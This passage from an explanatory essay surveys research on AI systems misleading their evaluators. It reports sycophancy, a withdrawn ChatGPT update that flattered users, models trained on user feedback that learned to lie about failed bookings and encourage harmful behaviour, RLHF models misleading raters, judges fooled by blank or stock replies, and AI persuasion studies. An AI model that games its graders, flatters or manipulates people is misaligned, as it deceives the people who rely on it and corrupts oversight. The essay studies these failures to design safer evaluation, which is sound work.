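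The most thorough separation is to score only text that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for an *Oracle*, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the system. Their *counterfactual Oracle* answers a question, and then a chance event decides whether people read the answer. In a small share of cases, the answer stays hidden from everyone, and a program later scores it by how close it came to the true result. Otherwise the Oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the two cases *reward mode* and *read mode*. Because the answer affects the Oracle's score only when nobody reads it, the Oracle gains nothing by making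 it persuasive.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned a fixed amount. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. An Oracle scored on public predictions would do best by predicting 10.5, because publishing that prediction would cause the company to earn 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5). The counterfactual Oracle learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw its predictions. Its public predictions stayed wrong because it was still forecasting what companies would earn if nobody saw them.

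*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) says this kind of solution should apply to incentive problems in many other contexts. It works when a program can check the answer without a person's judgment. The manager could use it for a forecast of June's price per parcel. It is harder to use for a recommendation, because people usually judge a recommendation by reading it.

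In Christiano's version, which he calls counterfactual oversight, people judge a random sample of a system's decisions. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that the sample is drawn after the system has decided, so the system can't behave well only when someone is going to check. This doesn't address the system's influence on the evaluator. If people judge the sampled texts by reading them, the texts that count towards training are exactly the ones that can influence the evaluator. For the counterfactual Oracle, only texts that nobody sees count towards training.

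The manager could avoid the influence by writing a recommendation without seeing the assistant's and letting a program score how similar the two are. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post that connects the two proposals, requires this independence. People may see the question when they prepare the correct answer, but not the system's output. But the assistant then learns to imitate the manager, and a simple measure of similarity would give a lower score to a better recommendation that the manager hadn't thought of.

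Turner objected in the comments that even this kind of scoring happens in a physical system that the output can affect, so the designers would still be running something that looks for ways to hurt them. The post's author replied that there is much less to attack if the output sits in a memory buffer until a simple formula compares it with an independently prepared answer, but conceded that training can't distinguish a model that tries to be accurate from one that tries to get a good score by any means, as long as neither has had a chance to cheat.

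## Single replies that mislead raters and automated judges

The usual way of training a chatbot on ratings is close to Christiano's proposal, because each reply is one action with one rating. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The developers give the model a prompt, score its replies using several reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated replies more likely. MONA would change almost nothing here, because a reply has no later rating to prepare for. If a model trained this way learns to mislead its evaluator, it does so within a single reply.

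The match isn't exact, because a reward model usually gives the score instead of a person. But the records of this training are the best available evidence on what agents learn when evaluators rate pieces of text one at a time.

### Agreeing with the reader

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear even when it is wrong or unhelpful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since replaced by newer models. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user said they liked or had written it, and less if the user said they disliked it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

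To see whether ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies for which people had picked the better one. A language model compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people picked. Raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points. A bias that small rarely decides a comparison, but it consistently favours agreement, so training can amplify it.

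The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. For each one, another model wrote 4,096 replies that agreed with the misconception, and the researchers kept the most convincing. The reward model preferred this reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the false reply 45% of the time. Human raters, who did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

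Ratings are only part of the cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy increased during that training, but using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced others. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models from five families at successive stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training dropped answers this way. If the objection named an alternative answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes learning from example answers as well as from ratings, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of ratings.

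Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that researchers had measured sycophancy in five ways but had not tested how people perceive the replies. The measurements therefore show that models change their answers to suit the user, but not how often those answers mislead users.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about a day.

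The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users rate a reply just after reading it, so flattery in the reply influences the rating.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the trial users liked the model. The trial had the same weakness as the training signal, since people who enjoy flattery will approve of it in both.

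In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would penalize flattery that users come to regret. But it also moves from rating replies towards rating outcomes, which brings back an incentive that Uesato and colleagues described: the assistant benefits from making its user easier to satisfy.

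### Training on users' own ratings

A few months before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied this kind of training in simulation. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and updated it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were themselves language models. In the four settings, the model learned different kinds of manipulation:

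| Setting | Turns in the conversation | What the model learned | Steps the manipulation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | To encourage harmful wishes, such as drug use | One |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with users, however extreme their views | One |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded | One, as the lie earns an immediate good rating |
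| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user goes ahead and later rates the chat higher | Two |

The last column is an interpretation based on Farquhar and colleagues' definition of a step. Only the advice setting relies on a later rating, so MONA should remove the main incentive only there. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic because the simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience.

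None of this required the model to plan ahead. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds even though the training method found better-rated replies only by random sampling. Williams and colleagues also trained over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this result to unstable training, so it is only weak evidence that longer horizons add little harm.

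Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of the simulated users rewarding encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. They point out that paid raters have some protection against this because the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can only use tricks that work on most raters.

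Filtering the training data was only partly effective. Before each update, another language model read the conversations and removed harmful ones. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began talking users out of their trips instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. This is harder to object to in any one conversation, and the filter did not remove it.

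### Raters with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most cited experiment with human raters, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained small language models with 7 billion parameters on ratings and asked people to judge replies from before and after the training.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it, and a rater had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model solved programming problems, and a rater had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. The raters were 35 experienced readers hired online and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions, one trained on general chatbot preferences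 and one on ratings of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

| Training | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong replies that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
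| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The replies were barely more correct than before. With the specialized reward model, the raters did worse than chance. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

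However, a later check of the code casts doubt on what this result implies about ordinary training. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (who also worked on the simulated-user study) reported that the software had cut the passages very short. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the training with the original flaws, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

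They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the other two setups or the study with human raters. In the programming task, the software also cut off about a third of the prompts. Wen and colleagues responded that missing information is realistic, since people in a hurry can't check long documents either.

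The raters still accepted those wrong replies, but the check weakens the claim that standard training on ratings will produce such replies whenever raters are fallible. In this experiment, the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, so it could raise its rating only by being more persuasive. An office assistant that had never seen the invoices would be in the same position, but one that had them could also raise its rating by getting the prices right.

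### Blank replies that pass as correct

Many developers now use a language model as the evaluator. In the simplest case, this *judge* receives a question, the correct answer and a reply, and decides only whether the reply matches the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in such judges that the researchers discovered when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only short stock phrases that would normally introduce a solution, and the judge was marking them correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated judges, about 94% of the model's replies ended up as one such phrase.

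Zhao and colleagues then gave several judges ten replies with no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock phrase, as answers to questions from five test sets. The table shows how often some of these judges marked the replies correct.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
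| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before retraining | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after ordinary training as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with added examples of empty replies | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last three rows show the effect of retraining. Ordinary training on 160,000 judged replies removed most of the errors. Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 replies containing only the first sentence of a solution, all labelled wrong, which removed nearly all the rest. None of these examples matched the ten test replies, so the judge had learned to reject a type of reply and not just specific strings. Its agreement with human verdicts was about as high as that of the judge trained without the extra examples.

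Other remedies were less reliable. Larger judges were not consistently safer. The 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 accepted more empty replies than the 7-billion and 14-billion versions. Zhao and colleagues also asked judges to reason before giving a verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. This lowered the 72-billion version's average from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion version's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

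Judges often have to do more than compare an answer with a known one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, where a judge checked each reply against a list of criteria. One training judge agreed with a separate reference panel of judges 76–82% of the time. Scores from that judge rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. A stronger judge, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, reduced the exploitation, but the panel still rejected a noticeable share of the criteria the judge newly credited.

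An agent can also exploit a judge with a single action outside a chat. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a set of test tasks for AI agents, used its automated checker as a training reward. On search tasks that required the agent to submit only one result, the agent learned to fill it with increasingly complex code-like text, which confused the language model doing the checking. Adding a general style check stopped this.

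### Which weakness a model finds first

A judge's errors do no harm in training until the model produces a reply that triggers one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how often the model writes each kind of empty or manipulative reply and how often the judge accepts it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of replies per training step to get the *exposure*, the expected number of undeserved rewards at each step. If a model writes a certain kind of reply 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a step with 256 replies produces about six such rewards (256 × 0.04 × 0.6).

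The researchers trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdicts as the only reward. Without help, only 19 of the model's 174,760 sampled replies fell into any of the 14 misleading kinds they studied. Even if the judge accepted all 19, the model would receive about eight undeserved rewards over 300 training steps, and in the runs where exploitation did take hold, it took between 234 and 804 such rewards. Because the model did not find the loopholes on its own, the researchers added examples of misleading replies to its earlier training, in different proportions.

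With these examples, the judge was exploited in 12 of the 33 main runs. The kind of reply with the highest exposure was the first to take over in all 12, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Counting a judge's mistakes was therefore a poor guide to what the model would learn. A judge's general accuracy did not help either. One judge was right more often than another (97.9% against 93.3%) but was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the other.

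Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about one time in six. The training method compares eight replies to the same problem and reinforces those that score better than the group. If the judge accepts a share q of the replies, the weight on an accepted reply is

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

This comes to about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the replies and about 0.7 when it accepts 64%, so an undeserved pass counts for much more when honest attempts mostly fail. This fits the corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which the model switched to correct answers once it could find them.

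Removing one loophole helped only briefly. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues made the judge automatically reject one kind of reply. In the two runs where they blocked the kind that the model had exploited first, the model began exploiting another kind only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Some newer judges are still vulnerable. Qwen3.6, released in 2026, accepted one of 14 meaningless replies on 84.7% of problems, although it rejected nearly all the others. Its successor, Qwen3.8, accepted each of the 14 at most 1.5% of the time.

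A system can also find such loopholes without any planted examples, as Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run shows. *Checking the Checkers* reports that five of ten runs against an automated judge also collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty replies. As in the earlier calculations, training quickly finds common mistakes but is unlikely to find very rare ones.

### How easily people notice

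MONA leaves single-step reward hacking to other methods, so it is useful only if single-step hacking is easier to detect than multi-step hacking, as Farquhar and colleagues believe. They expect a series of actions, with responses from the environment in between, to be harder to evaluate than a single action of the same length, but they accept that a very long or consequential single action is also hard to evaluate.

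Much of the evidence supports them. Wang and colleagues consider exploitation of surface features, such as length, flattery and formatting, the most common form of reward hacking. Any reader can see that a blank reply is not a solution. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Gaia2's developers fixed their checker after seeing the trick. By contrast, a monitor that read every summary missed the two-step hack in MONA's loan experiment.

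Yet flattery can be nearly as hard to see in a single reply. A warm comment on a poem looks harmless, and Sharma and colleagues identified the bias by asking about the same poem with different claims about who wrote it. The MONA researchers exposed the loan hack similarly, by changing only the applicant's nationality. The method takes less work for a single reply, because the tester changes one prompt and compares two texts, but somebody still has to think of the comparison. OpenAI had not run such a test before its update.

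Standard tests also missed some of the other one-step exploits. After the training in which 2% of simulated users rewarded encouragement, Williams and colleagues' model scored the same as before on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at finding flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write, but did little better than chance on the incorrect programs that Wen and colleagues' own training produced.

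The published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers can only report the exploits they recognize, and a reply that fooled every reader would look like an improvement. Most known cases are mild or easy to spot, as this bias would predict, so they are weak evidence about the cases nobody has found. Some known cases are serious, such as replies urging people to act on impulse, and most known cases come from models much weaker than those of late 2026.

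None of these experiments tested the same evaluator on a one-step exploit and a multi-step exploit of equal length, so the claim that single steps are easier to check still rests mainly on Farquhar and colleagues' reasoning. That reasoning is most convincing for short replies. A manager with last year's invoices can check the figures in a 200-word recommendation in a few minutes, but checking a 100-page analysis of every delivery firm, submitted by the assistant as one action, could take weeks.

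## How far one message can persuade a person

A 200-word recommendation is about as long as the messages political scientists use to study persuasion. In a typical experiment, some people read a message that argues for a policy, then rate how far they agree with the policy, usually from 0 to 100. The message's effect is the difference between their average rating and that of a control group that did not read it. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led most of the largest experiments of this kind with AI-written text. Some of these experiments also compare one message with a conversation, which is the closest anyone has come to comparing an action with a plan when the evaluator is a person.

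### The average message and the best draft

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and each doubling in model size added only about 0.9 points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the strongest models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers.

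To find out why larger models were more persuasive, the team scored the messages on features such as length, readability and emotional language. The only reliable predictor of persuasion was whether a message was coherent, on topic and on the assigned side. Once the team adjusted for this, a model's size no longer made a significant difference. The strongest models already had perfect scores on this measure, so making them bigger could not improve it. The team concluded that the persuasiveness of single messages would soon reach a ceiling, which it estimated at about 12 points.

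If that ceiling holds, one message can do only limited damage to a manager's judgment. Twelve points out of 100 is not much more than the 8 points by which the manager overrated the best of ten buttons in the earlier calculation, which involved no persuasion.

The ceiling applies to the average message, but an agent that searches among drafts sends its best one. After allowing for the model and the issue, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If these differences follow a bell curve and the agent knows which draft will persuade most, the best of ten drafts from an average-sized model would move readers by 5.8 + 1.54 × 3.4, or about 11 points, and the best of 1,000 by about 17. No real agent has that knowledge, and the bell curve may not hold for such extreme values. Still, a harder search can keep improving the best message after larger models stop improving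 the average one. Hackenburg and colleagues did not train the models to persuade, and they note that their ceiling may be too low for that reason.

### One message or a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of single messages and conversations, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Most participants chatted with a model that argued for a set position, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Others read a single 200-word message. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points and its conversations by about 9.0. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. For both models, one message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

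*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that a single generic message persuaded people about as much as a message tailored to the reader or a six-turn argument. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on school teaching, GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. All three approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. A six-turn interview, in which the model asked questions instead of arguing, often moved opinion less.

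These results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more. If a conversation were 50% more persuasive than a single message, as with GPT-4.5, it would have added only 1.3 to 2 points to effects as small as theirs, which they could have missed. Their conversations also lasted a few minutes at most. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between formats, but it compared only eight single-message conditions with four interactive ones.

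The gap between one message and several can be much larger when the reader is an AI. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), models tried to change a small language model's position on a seven-point scale. Their average gains with one message ranged from almost nothing to 0.23, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.27 with three rounds.

A conversation is only a rough analogue of a plan, because the persuader chooses each reply after seeing the reader's last answer and nobody rates the whole exchange in advance. Some of a conversation's advantage over a 200-word message may also come from its length, since the chatbots in Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, typically wrote 600 to 750 words per conversation. With those cautions, the *Levers* figures suggest that restricting a persuasive agent to one message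 would remove about a third of its effect on opinion. That is far less protection than a manager gets by rating one button press instead of a month of them.

Conversations have also become more persuasive than the 2024 ceiling for messages would suggest. Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who took its side on an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human campaign video. An earlier experiment by an overlapping team, using Claude 3.5, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But the newer experiments did not test single AI-written messages, so it is unclear whether those have improved too. In the *Levers* study, GPT-4.5's message did slightly better than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4.5 had probably taken more than five times as much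 computing power to train.

### Searching for the most persuasive reply

The *Levers* study also directly tests step-by-step search against human readers. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the system used best-of-n sampling, drafting at least 12 replies and sending the one with the highest predicted effect.

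Choosing among several drafts raised the effect of open models by 2.3 points, from 7.3. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 went from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on a base of 9.8. Choosing among 12 drafts did not improve their effect, while choosing among 20 added 0.8 points.

That is a small effect for so much selection. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, choosing among 12 drafts at each of seven turns amounts to up to 11 nats of selection, and choosing among 20 amounts to up to 14. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, about 5 nats cut a small model's accuracy on hard reasoning problems from 17% to 2%. On this evidence, people are much harder to sway than small reward models.

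However, the system chose whichever reply the reward model scored highest, and some of those replies must have scored well because the reward model was wrong about people. A persuader that relies on imperfect predictions of its reader therefore also suffers from the optimizer's curse, and wastes part of its search on replies that exploit errors in those predictions. More accurate predictions would reduce this waste. Hackenburg and colleagues give two more reasons to expect larger gains. Commercial models may write drafts so similar that the reward model has little to choose from, and the system compared only replies written under the same instructions, although instructions made a large difference to persuasion.

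### More claims, true or false

The conversations were persuasive mostly because of the number of checkable claims in them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to supply facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to the reader's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with an effect about 0.3 points larger.

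The claims also became less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 78% of its claims right under other instructions but 62% when told to use information. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points in the open models. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points and 16% of claims were inaccurate.

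When the team told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So searching for persuasive text favours text with many claims rather than lies in particular, but models that produce many claims get more of them wrong. A manager who reads a recommendation with 20 figures may be impressed by the number of figures and check only two or three.

People are also poor at noticing which claims are wrong, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study compared models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether readers felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Readers who saw more inaccurate claims still felt they had learned a lot, just as they did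 with accurate ones.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could win up to £1,000. The AI models beat every group. To see why, the team coached 43 of the debaters on the AI that had beaten them, and separately limited the AI's replies to about the length and speed of a debater's.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds to reply | Shift in opinion, in points |
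|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | 13.9 |

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and removed its advantage over the coached debaters. But the restricted AI kept about 70% of its persuasive effect while writing less than a fifth as much per reply. Because the experiment changed length and speed together, it can't show how much either one mattered.

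Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the role of information. The same instruction to supply facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive, but those that urged the reader to act, for instance by signing a petition, were more persuasive. These last results are correlations, since the models did not choose their tactics at random. But if different models persuade in different ways, a limit on the number of claims would not restrain all of them equally.

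### Opinions and approvals

All of these experiments measure whether people changed their minds, not whether the text misled them, and true and relevant facts change minds too. But some of the shift can't be due to the policy's merits. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the chatbots always argued against the participant's view. Averaged over two policies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 26 percentage points among people who had opposed a policy, and lowered it by 12 among people who had supported it. At most one of these movements can be towards the right answer. An agent that can argue well for either side can do so for whichever side raises its rating.

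A shift of a few points matters most when the evaluator has to say yes or no. Suppose the manager approves any proposal rated above a fixed line, and honest ratings follow a bell curve centred on that line with a standard deviation of 20 points. A 6-point boost, about what one message achieved, would win approval for an extra 12% of all proposals. A 14-point boost, like the one from the unrestricted AI's conversations, would win approval for an extra 26%. The limits on persuasion protect the manager well against terrible proposals, which would need a much larger boost, but poorly against mediocre ones.

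Approving something is also an action, and how much a message changes people's opinions is a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18). Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but was the worst for getting signatures.

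Signing rates varied little between strategies, which makes a correlation harder to detect, but a plateau in opinion change still doesn't imply a plateau in approvals. The effects on opinion were strongest among people who had not supported the petition, while the effects on signing were strongest among those who already did. A manager already inclined to change delivery firms may therefore be the easiest to push into signing a contract.

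Most of the change in opinion fades. In the *Levers* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained after a month. When participants in the debater experiments were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to help a manager who rates a recommendation right after reading it, when persuasion is strongest. But it does suggest that one persuasive message will distort later ratings less and less, and that a manager who waits a month before rating will be less swayed, although the advice may be out of date by then.

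### Learning one reader's weaknesses

In most of these experiments, models were told to persuade strangers. An agent that works for one evaluator for a long time could learn what persuades that person. So far, though, information about the reader has made models little more persuasive. In the *Levers* study, giving models a person's opinions and reasons, and sometimes their age, education and politics, added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points.

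Learning from one person's ratings would also be slow. Suppose the manager's ratings vary for reasons unrelated to style, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the assistant collects 100 ratings for each of two writing styles. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the assistant can reliably tell the styles apart only if their effects differ by at least about 6 points, which is as large as the whole effect of an average message.

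This protection is weaker than it looks, because an agent doesn't have to learn from the manager. If knowing who the reader is adds so little, people must respond to these arguments in similar ways, and whatever persuaded thousands of others will probably persuade the manager. An agent can also practise on an AI reader, which can rate many drafts. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied 8,800 attempts by two small models to change the beliefs of one AI reader, designed to be stubborn, about cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. It measured how each of 42 persuasion strategies related to the change in belief, and concluded that a reward for changing beliefs lets training favour whichever high-scoring strategies are easiest to find and exploit. Lyu and colleagues had found much the same with automated judges.

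### The missing experiment

None of these studies had an agent search increasingly hard for text that would raise people's ratings of a proposal whose true value the researchers knew. Wen and colleagues came closest, but they compared raters' verdicts only before and after training, without varying the amount of search.

A direct test could use the office example. Participants would rate recommendations for delivery contracts whose eventual costs the researchers already know. Some would choose from ten fixed options with no text from the agent. Others would read one 200-word recommendation, which the agent would pick from one, ten, 100 or 1,000 drafts using a model trained on other people's ratings. For another group, the agent would also have a long record of each participant's own ratings. A final group would read the same 200 words spread over several turns, so that length would not affect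 the comparison between one action and several.

The researchers would need to measure the gap between each rating and the one a well-informed person would give with plenty of time. A higher rating alone would not be enough, because better drafts should get higher ratings. The researchers could also ask for a rating after every turn to measure the effect of the first message alone. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses that method, recording people's beliefs throughout four-turn conversations with GPT-5.

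If the gap stopped growing after about ten drafts, people would have the robustness that Shah thinks an evaluator needs, at least against that amount of search. If it kept growing up to 1,000 drafts, even for readers who had seen only one message, that would support Turner's exception for text. If individual ratings again vary by 20 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two groups takes about 1,600 people in each. That is well within the size of experiments Hackenburg's teams have already run.

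## Shorter messages, smaller menus and smaller steps

An assistant that can write anything has many ways to sway its manager, so a designer might limit what it writes. The assistant could choose from a list, write ten words instead of 200, or submit its recommendation one sentence at a time. Each limit also rules out some useful advice, and an assistant can regain much of the lost freedom by making many small choices.

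### A fixed menu

When the manager writes the labels on ten buttons, the assistant can only choose among them. Economists study this arrangement as delegation, in which someone lets a better-informed agent decide, but only from a menu, because the agent may have different goals.

The main advantage is that the manager can study every option before the assistant uses any. Reading 1,000 stock letters for ten minutes each would take about 170 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, whereas nobody could read all 10^361 possible messages of 200 words. The manager can remove any letter that turns out to be misleading, and the assistant can't write a replacement.

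A shorter menu may leave out the best option. Suppose the options vary in quality as much as the manager's ratings vary through error, and both follow a bell curve. On average, the top-rated of ten options is 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical option, and the top-rated of 1,000 is 2.3 standard deviations better. The manager overrates the winner by the same amounts, but still gets a better result from the longer menu. With errors like these, shortening the menu only makes the expected result worse. A shorter menu helps when a few options would fool the manager completely and the manager can find and remove them beforehand.

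A form with blanks is a compromise between a fixed menu and free text. The assistant might fill in "Sign with [firm] until [date] at [price] per parcel", with ten firms, 365 dates and 1,000 prices allowed. That makes 3.65 million possible messages, too many to read in advance, but the assistant controls none of the wording. It can still enter a false price, which a program can catch by comparing it with the firm's written offer.

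Farquhar and colleagues discuss the similar precaution of letting an agent take only low-risk actions. For example, designers might prevent an agent that operates a computer from permanently deleting files. This works when designers know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to bring about any given result. A button that sends an email the assistant wrote would meet neither condition.

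A menu also limits only one choice at a time. A keyboard is a menu of a few dozen characters, and someone who presses enough keys can write anything. A menu protects the evaluator only if each choice has a fixed meaning of its own, as "renew the contract" does, and nobody reads the sequence of choices as a text.

### Ten words or two hundred

A length cap limits how many words the assistant can use, but not which ones. Assuming six characters per word and one bit per character, the limits compare as follows.

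| What the assistant may submit | Bits | Possible submissions |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten buttons | 3.3 | 10 |
| One of 1,000 stock letters | 10 | 1,000 |
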